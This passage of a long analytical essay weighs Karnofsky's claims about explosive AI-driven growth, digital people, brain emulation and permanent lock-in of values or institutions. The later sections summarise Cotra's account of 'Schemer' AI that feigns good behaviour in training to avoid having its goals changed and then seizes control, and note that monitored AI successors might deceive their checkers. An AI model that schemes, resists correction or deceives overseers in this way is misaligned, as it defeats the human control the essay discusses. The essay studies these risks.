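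Official forecasters look less far ahead and project growth from its components. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes projections for the US Congress, combines expected growth in the labour force with expected growth in output per worker. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that output will grow by an average of 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036. In the full outlook, CBO (2026) expects wider use of generative AI to raise productivity growth, while an ageing population holds back the labour supply. The think tank AEI puts this AI boost at 0.1 percentage points a year, which would make the economy about 1% larger by 2036. Douglas Elmendorf, a former CBO director quoted in Columbia Gorge News, would assume a bigger boost, though he doubts anyone can know the right number.

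The International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes projections only about five years ahead, whereas the OECD has scenarios that run for decades. Karger and colleagues compared nine forecasts of American growth for 2025–2029. Eight fell between 1.9% and 2.1%, including those of the IMF, the OECD and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), while the White House budget office forecast 2.8%. For the late 2040s, the OECD and CBO project slower growth, one at 1.3% and the other at 1.6%. OECD researchers have separately estimated that AI could raise annual productivity growth by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points for a decade in the countries most exposed to it. Even the top of that range would bring American growth to only a little over 3%.

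In October 2026, CBO's director said that economic growth alone could stabilize US government debt only if it reached 5–6% a year, which he called "probably not plausible" (Ma, 2026, *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone*). Explosive growth is at least five times as fast.

### Whether these methods could show an explosion

The tiny chance of explosive growth in the statistical projections comes from the model's assumptions, and the data couldn't have overturned it. In the model that Müller and his colleagues use, the global growth rate can drift for decades but tends to return to a long-run average. The data contain almost no information about how far it can drift, so the projections depend on what the modellers assume. When they allowed for more drift, the range widened and the central projection fell, because growth in rich countries had slowed in the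 last 25 years of the data. The model also leaves out the feedback that produces hyperbolic growth, in which a larger economy grows faster.

The model has also had trouble predicting changes much smaller than explosive growth. When Müller and colleagues gave it data only up to 1977, about half of the countries later fell in the bottom quarter of its predictions relative to the world trend. It did reasonably well with data up to 1987 and up to 1997.

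CBO's method has a different weakness. It counts workers, which makes sense as long as the economy needs people to do the work. If machines could do the work instead, a shrinking labour force would no longer hold output down, and the projection would omit the main source of growth.

History gives some reason to take explosive growth seriously. When Roodman fitted his accelerating curve to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 fell near the top of the curve's predicted range, and a forecaster who had assumed steady growth would have been further off. But it is also easy to expect an acceleration that doesn't come. The general-purpose technologies invented since 1870 have not shifted American growth from about 2% a year. The long-range projections are a good guide to the rest of this century if AI turns out to be another technology of that kind, but they don't show whether it will be.

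Experts in a survey face no such restriction and can give any number. But Christensen and his colleagues published their survey before ChatGPT existed, so more recent forecasts about AI itself are better evidence.

### Forecasts of what AI will add

The best-known low estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. In 2024 he calculated that over ten years AI would raise American productivity by a total of at most 0.55% and output by a total of at most 0.90%, according to Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*. The yearly effect on output would be less than a tenth of a percentage point.

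Acemoglu multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI will take over by the average cost saving on each. For example, if AI cut costs by 15% on tasks that made up 5% of the economy, productivity would rise by 0.75%. His result is small because he thought most of the tasks within AI's reach were of low value, or that AI couldn't yet do them reliably.

Acemoglu also left out any effect of AI on the process of science, because he thought large advances of that sort unlikely within ten years. Karnofsky's argument depends on that effect. Acemoglu's estimate therefore provides very little evidence for or against the most important century hypothesis, even if it proves exactly right about the decade it covers.

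His reason for the omission now looks weaker. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), reports that AI already appears to be speeding up research. Its examples include an apparent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, and the use of AI coding tools in AI research. But a proof does not raise economic output by itself, and Acemoglu's bound on output could still hold.

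Later estimates vary widely. In one, from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, AI raises output by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. Other economists expect AI to add 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth, but think this boost would fade unless AI also automated the production of ideas. Agrawal and colleagues expect human judgement to remain essential to parts of science for about another decade, and would call even a doubling of growth from 2% to 4% transformational.

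Karger and his colleagues went further in their survey by asking what would happen if AI became extremely capable. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they questioned 69 economists, 52 AI experts (employees of AI companies and policy researchers), 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions), and about 400 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average to complete. Coefficient Giving, Karnofsky's former employer, paid for the research.

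Respondents gave an overall forecast and another for a "rapid" scenario. In that scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, automated researchers finish years of work in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. The scenario also requires the machines to be as cheap and reliable as people. The table shows the median forecasts of average yearly growth in American output over five years.

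| | Overall, 2025–2029 | Overall, 2045–2049 | Rapid AI, 2025–2029 | Rapid AI, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average. Although the scenario describes something close to PASTA, the median economist expects growth of only 3.5% fifteen to twenty years after its arrival. The American economy would be about 25% larger in 2050 than in the overall forecast. By contrast, *Explosive growth from AI automation*, by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, puts the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50% if AI can broadly replace human labour.

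Economists most often cited slow adoption, noting that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, trade wars and ageing populations, and some thought unrest or mass withdrawal from work could hold back output in the rapid scenario. The comparison with electricity is weaker than it looks, because people had to redesign and rewire factories, whereas the AI in this scenario could do much of its own installation. Regulators and customers could still be slow to accept it.

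This is real evidence against Karnofsky, since many of these people study growth or AI for a living and the survey described his kind of AI to them. But only about 3% of the experts whom Karger's team contacted completed it. The medians also leave out the extremes, and could be the same even if every respondent gave a 10% chance of 30% growth. In the rapid scenario, the AI experts' combined forecast gives at least a one-in-ten chance of growth of 10% or more. But the researchers counted every answer above 10% as 10%, so the combined forecasts can't show how likely anyone thought explosive growth was.

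### Growth and productivity in 2025 and 2026

Economic data so far show no sign of explosive growth. In January, CBO (2026) estimated that American output had grown by 1.9% in 2025. In May, an adviser to the president forecast 5% growth for 2027. *Waiting for the Troika Mid-Session Review Forecast* (Chinn, 2026) showed that by August, reported output was tracking the average forecast private economists had made in April.

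Output per hour rose by about 2.5% over the year to early 2026, but it can rise for reasons other than better technology, such as firms buying more machines or working the existing ones harder. In *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, Luck cites a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes both effects and grew by only 0.07%. Carollo and co-authors at the Federal Reserve likewise find that AI's effect on total productivity has been small, and that the recent pickup mostly began before generative AI spread.

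Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, is more optimistic. In July 2026 he told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that AI might have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019 (冯 2026). He said some firms have become less productive for now because they hire people to experiment with AI. Most have hardly begun to use it, and perhaps 10% have worked out how to gain a lot from it. He expects productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, rather than the 10% that some in Silicon Valley imagine.

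AI has had a much clearer effect on investment. Carollo and colleagues describe a surge in spending on data centres large enough to push up the price of memory chips and add to inflation. Building a data centre counts as output whether or not the AI inside it ever makes anyone more productive, so this spending mainly reflects what companies expect. On 23 July 2026 the seven largest American technology companies lost about $800 billion in market value, amid investors' worries that such spending was out of control.

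These figures show that today's AI is not yet transforming the economy as a whole. They tell us much less about Karnofsky's thesis, because he expects explosive growth only once research is automated, and even the weak-link models that end in explosive growth start slowly. Several more years of 2–3% growth would fit both views. Slow growth would be strong evidence against Karnofsky's thesis if it lasted long after AI had taken over research.

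### Interest rates as a test

Financial markets might contain earlier information, because today's prices depend on what investors expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that if investors expected transformative AI soon, real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high. People who expect to be much richer want to borrow and spend now. People who expect to be dead have no reason to save. In either case borrowers must pay more interest to persuade anyone to lend. The standard equation is roughly

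r = d + kg + x

where r is the real interest rate, d is people's impatience, g is the growth of consumption, k measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people as they get richer, and x is the yearly chance of extinction. If d is 1%, k is 1 and nobody fears extinction, growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

Real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first proposed, in an EA Forum post, using them to test whether markets expect transformative AI. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong. Rates have not risen sharply since. CBO's January forecast put the yield on ten-year government bonds at a little over 4% through 2028, with inflation falling towards 2%, which implies a real rate of about 2%.

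Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, thinks that expecting transformative AI should raise interest rates even more. If a household's share of the income from AI depends on its wealth when the AI arrives, households will compete to build up wealth beforehand. In his model, this competition could push one-year interest rates to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without it.

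Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Somebody who expects AI to bring new goods, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life, might save more to afford them, which would lower interest rates. Government debt also affects rates, and CBO attributes part of their recent rise to it, so even a jump in rates would be hard to interpret.

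The test is also much better at detecting certainty of explosive growth than a modest probability of it. With the numbers above, if investors were sure that growth would be 2% for twenty years and then 30% for ten, the 30-year real rate would be about 12%. If they gave this only a 10% chance and otherwise expected 2% throughout, the rate would be about 3.3%, barely above the 3% they would demand with no chance of an explosion. Money repaid in a world where everyone is rich is worth little to the lender, so the futures without an explosion largely determine the rate. A 10% chance of extinction over the thirty years would raise the rate by about the same amount. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors do not confidently expect an explosion in the next few decades, but weak evidence against a claim like Karnofsky's that transformative AI has a two-in-three chance of arriving by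 2100, with much of that probability falling after a 30-year bond would mature.

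## Digital people, growth and a stable civilization

Forecasts of output don't cover who would live in a much larger economy. Karnofsky thinks the inhabitants might mostly be digital people, and that their arrival could change the world even more than fast growth would.

In the introduction to *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a computer simulation of a particular person in a virtual environment. The simulation reacts to virtual hunger, weather or an inbox as that person would. The most likely way to make one is mind uploading, which means scanning someone's brain in enough detail to run a working copy as software. In the companion *Digital People FAQ*, he also counts minds that don't come from a brain scan as digital people, provided they have moral worth and are at least as capable as people today. A digital person could answer email, join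 video calls or steer a robot, so a company could hire one much as it hires a remote worker.

### Copying, speed and resets

Most of the consequences follow from digital people being software. Whoever runs the computer could copy them, pause them, restore them from an earlier save or change their speed. Copying them would make Karnofsky's imaginary Duplicator real. A digital scientist running at a thousand times human speed would get through a year's thinking in about nine hours. Running her at a thousandth of human speed would cost roughly a thousandth as much as running her at human speed.

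Temporary copies of digital people are more practical if they can be run slowly once their work is done. In *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)*, Karnofsky describes someone who copies himself to finish a work report on time. The copy wakes up and learns that he is the temporary one. He can write half the report and then cease to exist, while the original carries on without his memories of that day. If he considers that dying, he can write his half and retire to a community that runs very slowly. He can also stay at full speed as a kind of identical twin, but then neither of them may make a temporary copy again. If retired copies ran at a thousandth of normal speed, a thousand of them would need about as much computing power as one worker at normal speed.

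Digital people could also experiment on themselves. A trial of meditation now needs a lot of volunteers, because any two people differ in many ways. A digital person could have one copy meditate for several years and compare it with a copy that didn't. Karnofsky suspects that social science has lagged behind physics and chemistry mainly because clean comparisons like this are hard to make.

The cost of all this depends on how much computing power a mind needs. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts and compared several ways of estimating this, such as adding up the calculations needed to model the brain's mechanisms and deriving an upper limit from the energy the brain uses. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough to do tasks as well as a brain, given the right software.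 He finds estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ are needed.

Suppose a laboratory makes 1,000 copies of one trained researcher and runs each at ten times human speed. Together they do 10,000 years of work every year. If running one researcher at human speed takes 10¹⁵ operations a second, the laboratory needs 10¹⁹ operations a second. In 2020 a chip that could do 10¹⁴ operations a second cost about $10,000, so the 100,000 chips needed would have cost about $1 billion. The table repeats this calculation for other estimates. These figures leave out electricity, buildings and any extra memory.

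| Operations a second for one researcher | Where the figure comes from | Cost of the chips at 2020 prices |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | Low end of Carlsmith's plausible range | $10 million |
| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith's best guess | $1 billion |
| 10¹⁷ | High end of his plausible range | $100 billion |
| 10¹⁸ | Sandberg and Bostrom's lowest figure for emulation | $1 trillion |
| 10²¹ | Carlsmith thinks a higher requirement unlikely | $1,000 trillion |

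An AI can do a researcher's job in whatever way takes the least computation, but a copy of a particular person has to reproduce how that person's brain works. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that this would take 10¹⁸, 10²² or 10²⁵ operations a second, depending on the level of detail, as listed in AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*. Carlsmith was not estimating this, so his best guess is a better guide to the computing power needed for AI than for Karnofsky's central case.

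Brain simulations may also be hard to speed up. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simplified neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics chips (GPUs). *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) reports that five minutes of simulated brain activity took about ten hours to compute, or 120 times as long. The chips spent much of that time waiting for messages from one another, and adding more chips doesn't necessarily shorten the wait.

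### Growth and wages in a digital economy

Software can't dig up ore or build a factory, so an economy full of digital people might soon run short of physical goods. Karnofsky answers that to keep increasing their numbers, digital people would only have to design computers and direct the robots that supply the materials, factories and energy for those computers. He makes this argument in a footnote to the final section of *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, and it is much the same as his answer for AI.

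This seems possible in principle, but growth would then depend on how fast robots can build things. If a robot-run chip factory took five years to build another one, extra designers couldn't double the number of computers every month until they found a much faster way to build factories.

Karnofsky took many of these ideas from *The Age of Em* (2016), in which Robin Hanson tries to predict in detail how a society of uploaded minds would work. Hanson expects intense competition and low wages, because copying would make skilled workers very easy to supply. If running one more researcher costs $20,000 a year and her work sells for $100,000, people will keep making copies until her pay falls to nearly $20,000. As computers get cheaper, wages fall further, eventually becoming too low to feed a person with a body. Total output could soar in the meantime, with most of the gains going to the owners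 of computers, energy and land.

Karnofsky finds the book overly specific and doubts that a real digital society would resemble it much. His own illustrative scenario is gentler, because regulators give digital people full legal rights from the start. Anyone who makes a copy must first buy it a contract with a server company, lasting until perhaps 100 years after the original person's birth. A copy of a 40-year-old would need sixty years of computing, which at constant prices costs sixty times as much as one year.

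Such a rule would stop employers from making a worker for a day and then deleting her. It would also slow the copying that is supposed to make growth explosive, and countries without the rule could outproduce those with it. Karnofsky recognises a related danger, that people might race to copy themselves to dominate the population. Unless governments could agree on such rules and enforce them, something like Hanson's low-wage economy seems more likely than the gentler scenario.

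### Control of the environment

Rulers grow old and die, and their successors often want something different. Digital people wouldn't have to age or die, and their surroundings wouldn't have to wear out as long as somebody kept the computers running.

Whoever controlled a virtual environment could write its rules. Karnofsky imagines a community of digital people whose government turns authoritarian and repeals their rights. Its leader gains access to the virtual world's code and changes it so that nobody can remove her from power. If a revolt is about to succeed, the software blocks it or resets the community to an earlier state. The reset includes the people, so the rebels might not remember rebelling.

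Someone outside could still hack or destroy the server. But digital people could live wherever there was enough energy, material and room for computers, so they could settle space much more easily than biological humans. After a long expansion, the server might be light-years away from anybody who wanted to interfere.

The same control could make life extremely good. Digital people could be free of hunger, disease and unwanted pain, and their environment could block the signals that correspond to being punched or shot. It could also prevent anyone from becoming a dictator. In the worst version, the law lets server owners run whatever they want. They could copy people without consent, experiment on the copies, force them to work and publish the files so that anyone with a server could do the same. Karnofsky thinks the early years could irreversibly determine which kind of world results.

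Resets are less secure than they sound because somebody has to decide when to use them. A ruler who remembers what happened before each reset can change her mind, fall out with her engineers or make a mistake in the code. She could reset herself too, but then she couldn't learn from experience, which would be dangerous if she had rivals. Software can easily check who holds an office, but it is harder to check whether that person still shares the founder's beliefs. So virtual environments are a plausible way to control a population, but they don't by themselves keep the controller's goals fixed. AI-run institutions might do that, and they wouldn't require digital people.

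### Brain emulation in 2025 and 2026

Karnofsky wrote in 2021 that neuroscience was nowhere near ready for mind uploading. That is still true, although parts of the work have become much cheaper.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which reproduces what a brain does, from an emulation, which does so by reproducing the processes inside the brain that cause its behavior. To emulate a brain, researchers have to map its wiring, record its activity and build a model that fits both. The report estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

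Mapping has advanced furthest. *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, 2026) describes the largest wiring diagram of a whole brain (a connectome) so far. It covers 166,700 neurons in a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour. A human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons. In the largest piece of human brain mapped in this much detail, about a cubic millimetre, people had fully checked only 104 neurons when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote.

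The cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome, published in 1986, to about $100 for small animals today. At $100 per neuron, a human connectome would cost $8.6 trillion. Schons calculates that the cost would have to fall to about one cent per neuron to map a human brain for $1 billion.

Recording activity is harder. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with enough detail to tell the cells apart. For the worm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons, the most anyone has recorded is roughly half. Whole-brain recordings of mammals may not be possible for a long time, so researchers would have to infer how living neurons behave from the structure and chemistry of dead tissue, which they don't yet know how to do.

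In March 2026 Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming and eating, and its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) reported 91% "behavior accuracy" but acknowledged that the fly couldn't form long-term memories. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* explains that the brain model only chose commands such as "walk forward", while ready-made controllers in the simulated body moved the legs. A short list of rules could therefore have produced much the same video.

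Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) showed in *The digital sphinx* that such videos prove little. They connected a worm's neural wiring to a simulated fly body and trained an artificial network to translate between them. The simulated fly walked realistically, even though the worm has no legs. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and a co-author of the 2025 report, agreed in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the company's fly was not a full copy.

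By September, hobbyists were using the new male fly connectome to play video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, points out that a connectome gives the number of connections between neurons but not the exact strength or delay of each one, and that much of the skill in such demonstrations comes from whatever people train on top of the connectome.

Schons thinks an accurate emulation of a fly or a young fish could arrive in three to eight years. If that works, he optimistically expects a mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. But he says the human emulation could cost ten times as much and take 20 to 50 years longer, possibly until the 2090s.

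Karnofsky's hope for digital people within decades depends on AI making research much faster. Schons doubts that AI would speed up emulation that much, because researchers have to prepare and scan physical tissue, and chemistry and physics limit how fast many steps can go. He also expects the first human emulations to combine data from many brains, so they wouldn't be copies of any particular person. The laboratory in the example above would then have no trained researcher to copy, and would presumably have to educate an emulation first, though only once.

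### Whether digital people would be conscious

Karnofsky believes that a detailed enough simulation of a person would be conscious for the same reasons the person is. In one thought experiment, a surgeon replaces his neurons one at a time with electronic devices that send exactly the same signals. His behaviour never changes, so he never remarks that his experience is fading. Eventually his whole brain is a computer, which the surgeon could remove and connect to a virtual body. In another, Karnofsky argues with his digital copy, who claims to be conscious and reasons about consciousness exactly as he does.

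These thought experiments show that the copy would claim to be conscious, but it would do so whether or not it was, because Karnofsky stipulates that it behaves as he does. Someone who thinks consciousness requires living tissue can accept every step and conclude that Karnofsky's experience vanished without his being able to report it. Karnofsky's best reply is that living tissue would then play no special part in why people say they are conscious, so it would be odd to treat such statements as good evidence of consciousness in humans but not in the copy. He cites a survey in which 56.5% of philosophers accept physicalism, roughly the view that the mind is entirely physical, and expects most of them to agree with him about simulations, though he says this is only his impression of the field.

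His claims about growth and stability don't depend on digital people being conscious. Unconscious copies would work just as hard, and would still believe they were conscious and try to preserve their values. Consciousness mainly affects how good or bad the result would be. If the copies had no experiences, a galaxy full of them might be worth very little in itself, and people who uploaded themselves to live longer would have died.

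### What AI agents leave of the premise

AI companies already run many copies of the same language model at once, and can pause them or restore them to an earlier state. But these copies are not emulations of people. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. It might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up, whereas an emulation of the writer would either remember or say that it couldn't.

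The difference hardly matters for Karnofsky's growth argument, which doesn't need digital people. AI systems that do research could restore the feedback loop between output and ideas without anybody scanning a brain, and would probably do it first and more cheaply. Schons estimates that even a human-scale model with the simplest possible neurons would need about 20,000 GPUs, so emulated workers might struggle to compete with AI for jobs. In Karnofsky's own account, too, AI arrives first and then helps to invent digital people.

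The argument about stability is more affected if AI does most of the work while people keep their bodies, because the citizens would still age, have children and disagree with their parents, and no ruler could reset them. Virtual environments would make a civilization stable only if most of the people who mattered politically lived inside them.

Some AI agents may also be, or become, digital people in Karnofsky's broader sense. He allows that an agent could be skilled without having moral worth, so capable behaviour doesn't settle the question. But if these agents did have moral worth, their owners would already have the kind of control over them that he warns about.

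## How values or institutions could become permanently fixed

Karnofsky's claim about the galaxy depends on lock-in, a state in which rulers, values or institutions stay fixed for a very long time and later generations cannot change them. Without it, wars, new religions and further inventions could undo whatever people set up this century.

Karnofsky first argued that lock-in was possible by describing virtual environments that reset themselves whenever something important changed. In a November 2021 post, he called lock-in a weak point of the series and his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), a report on artificial general intelligence (AGI) by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes a much more careful case, which doesn't require anyone to live inside a computer. Finnveden wrote the report during an internship at Open Philanthropy, where Riedel had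 earlier made notes on the subject, so this part of the case also comes from Karnofsky's circle.

### What has ended regimes and creeds

Many rulers have wanted to keep things as they were forever, but death usually stopped them. Stalin died in 1953, and within three years his successor had denounced him. Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2005), thinks that how long a totalitarian regime lasts depends mainly on succession. He argues that a regime can't shield its future leaders from foreign ideas without falling dangerously behind freer rivals. He concludes that the great dangers are any technology that helps solve the problem of succession and any movement towards world government, which would remove the rivals.

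People have also used force to wipe out creeds. Pope Innocent III's crusade of 1209–1229 killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of a Christian sect in southern France, and by 1350 the sect had vanished from Europe. William MacAskill gives this example in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), written for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

The table lists the main causes of change and what advanced AI might do about each. The middle column contains engineering claims, and the right-hand column mostly political ones.

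| Cause of change | How AI might remove it | What people would also have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders die | AI systems that don't age carry on a leader's aims | Trust the AI with real power |
| New generations want something else | Designers choose what their AI successors want | Accept the design, or lack the power to object |
| Subjects rebel | AI soldiers and police stay loyal | Let one authority control all of them |
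| Goals drift | Error-corrected copies preserve the original | Resist the temptation to edit it |
| Disasters strike | Better forecasts, and backups in many places | Keep paying for both |
| Inventions shift power | Research runs out of major discoveries | Hold the regime together until then |
| Outsiders conquer | One power dominates, or defence beats attack | Win, or reach a settlement with rivals |

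All the engineering could succeed and still leave the world as changeable as before, if no group ever gained enough control to use it.

### How AI could hold a goal steady

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call a feature of the world locked in at some date if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then, but only a much smaller set of outcomes has any real chance afterwards. A locked-in society can therefore keep changing, as long as it stays within that set.

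To illustrate other researchers' account of how AI could make institutions permanent, MacAskill supposes that one power already dominates the world and wants to keep a constitution forever. It trains an AI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It staffs the police and armed forces with AI systems loyal to the constitution, which also stop anyone from building disloyal ones. It stores copies of the original AI in many places. As the working systems learn and change, it periodically reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to settle constitutional cases.

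Finnveden and his co-authors conclude that such an institution could pursue its goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself.

The best-supported step in the argument is that copying can preserve the AI. Suppose its keepers store it in ten places, each copy has a 1% chance of failing in any year, and they replace failed copies every year. If the failures are unrelated, the probability that all ten copies fail in the same year is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. The chance of losing the AI within a billion years is then about one in 100 billion.

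But this calculation holds only if failures are unrelated. If a war, or a flaw shared by all the copies, has a one-in-a-million chance each year of ruining them all, the AI has only a 37% chance of lasting a million years, however many copies there are.

An AI's goals are also harder to preserve than its file. A neural network's goals aren't stored separately where engineers can lock them, so they might change if the system keeps learning. Reloading the original to check later systems would help, but those systems would have learned far more and might be able to deceive it. Freezing everything would prevent drift but leave the regime badly prepared for surprises. The designers would also first have to give the AI the goal they intend, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

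A regime wouldn't need all the means of keeping power permanently at the start. MacAskill describes a government that can secure its power for ten years, uses them to secure another twenty, and uses those to secure forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the periods keep doubling, it takes 27 of them to pass a billion years. A government with a 10% chance of losing power in each period would have about a 6% chance of lasting that long. If the risk started at 10% and halved every period, the chance would be about 81%. To have a good chance, then, the regime must keep reducing its risk per period even though each period is twice as long as the last. MacAskill gives reasons why this might happen, but no evidence from a regime that has done it.

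### Seizing power and dividing it

The most direct route begins with one group getting far ahead. Karnofsky suggests that developing PASTA a few months before anyone else could amount to a lead of several centuries in science and technology. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, points out that much slower growth might be enough. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of the world economy to about 15%, and he imagines a similar acceleration taking China or the United States from 15% to 95%. The 95% figure is a little high, since a country that started at 15% and outgrew the rest of the world by the same factor as Britain did would end up with about 76%.

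A richer country can't necessarily conquer a poorer one, either. North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output, but its nuclear weapons and artillery give it far more than a twentieth of South Korea's influence. If growth accelerated in several countries at once, perhaps none of them would get ahead.

Any ruler who did win would find it easier to keep power than past dictators did. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) observes that it is hard to ensure human supporters stay loyal, and that it would be much easier with AI supporters. MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AI in the 1950s to imitate him closely, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. He also thinks a later dictatorship might need little surveillance, because it could design citizens who liked it.

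Rivals might instead agree to divide power between them. States now struggle to make binding promises because no court can force a sovereign country to keep its word. Two countries could in principle align all their military and police AI with the same treaty, so that neither could order its forces to break it. They would have to solve the engineering problem of verifying the goals of each other's systems and the political problem of letting inspectors in.

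Space settlement could make a division of power permanent. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever holds one first may keep it for good. MacAskill calculates that launching small probes to every star system in the galaxy, and to other galaxies, would probably take no more than minutes or hours of the Sun's energy output. The rule for allocating star systems, whether first come, first served or an auction, might then determine who holds power indefinitely.

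### Outcomes that nobody chooses

Values or institutions could become permanently fixed without anyone choosing them. Assadi, who wrote his paper at the Center for the Governance of AI, uses farming as a precedent. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, and most people probably wouldn't have chosen to switch. But farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. After thousands of years, nearly everybody lived by farming.

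That pattern ended when industry transformed the farming societies. A new pattern might last if there were no major inventions left to upset it. Assadi describes digital minds that competition gradually reshapes into tireless workers, and space settlers who come to want little except more settlements. Karnofsky thinks that military competition is the source of change most likely to survive advanced technology, but that its results could be predictable, with the hardest-working and most aggressive beings filling most of the galaxy.

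Assadi thinks three things could prevent competition from determining the future: a world government, strong coordination between states, or a strong advantage for defenders. Assadi doesn't argue for any particular probabilities, but as an illustration, somebody who gives each a 50% chance if the others have failed should put the chance of having none at 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or one in eight. If competition would inevitably win without them, that person should put the chance of an unchosen future at one in eight or higher. These conditions could also let somebody fix values on purpose.

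*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a more gradual process, in which officials write the values of 2026 into AI systems that allocate resources, people's values change, and by 2050 the systems are working against what people want. Governments routinely replace outdated software, so the mismatch would be temporary unless they had lost the ability to run things themselves. The paper argues that they might lose it, because rebuilding human expertise would cost money that AI systems could use more productively.

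### Misaligned AI and extinction

The AI itself might end up deciding which values or institutions become permanent. Ajeya Cotra explained how in *Why AI Alignment Could Be Hard With Modern Deep Learning*, a guest post for Karnofsky's series. Deep learning adjusts a neural network by trial and error until it scores well on a task, and its designers see how it behaves but understand little of how it works inside. Cotra compares the designers to an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. Some candidates are "Saints" who want to help, some are "Sycophants" who want the child's approval whatever happens later, and some are "Schemers" who want the company. All three can do well in any interview the child could devise.

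Her example of a Schemer is an AI trained to design drugs. Early in training, understanding physics and chemistry nearly always leads to better drugs, so training happens to produce a system that wants that understanding for its own sake. Later it learns enough about the world to realise that it is an AI in training and that people would change its goal if they noticed it, so it acts as a Saint would until people can no longer control it. After that, systems like it might decide what kind of galaxy-wide civilization to build.

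Cotra says people disagree enormously about this possibility. Optimists doubt that such systems will have long-term goals, or expect training to produce honest systems more easily than devious ones. They also hope to reward AI systems for reporting on one another. Pessimists answer that Schemers don't care about approval and would do better by cooperating against humans. They also fear that AI powerful enough to settle the long-run future might arrive only a couple of years after the first true Schemers.

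Solving alignment would make an AI takeover less likely but a permanent dictatorship more feasible, because a dictator would need AI that keeps the goals he gives it. Cotra's argument does not show that a takeover would fix values permanently, since the AI would have to keep its own goals steady while it built successors, and it might find that as hard as we do.

Human extinction is the most extreme case, since no later human could reverse it. MacAskill argues that even extinction might not leave our part of the universe without a civilization. If other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another intelligent species would evolve on Earth and build one. Failing that, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe. If both chances are taken as one half, there is a three-quarters chance that another civilization would replace ours.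 Lowering the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would then raise the chance that any civilization exists here by only a quarter of a percentage point.

An AI takeover would probably still leave a civilization, but one run by AI. People who call it a long-term disaster are therefore judging that an AI civilization would be worse than a human one. MacAskill makes this point against longtermists who think that only extinction has lasting effects. If they can make that judgement, he sees no strong reason why they couldn't also judge whether a world dominated by America would be better than one dominated by China.

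### Doubts about permanence

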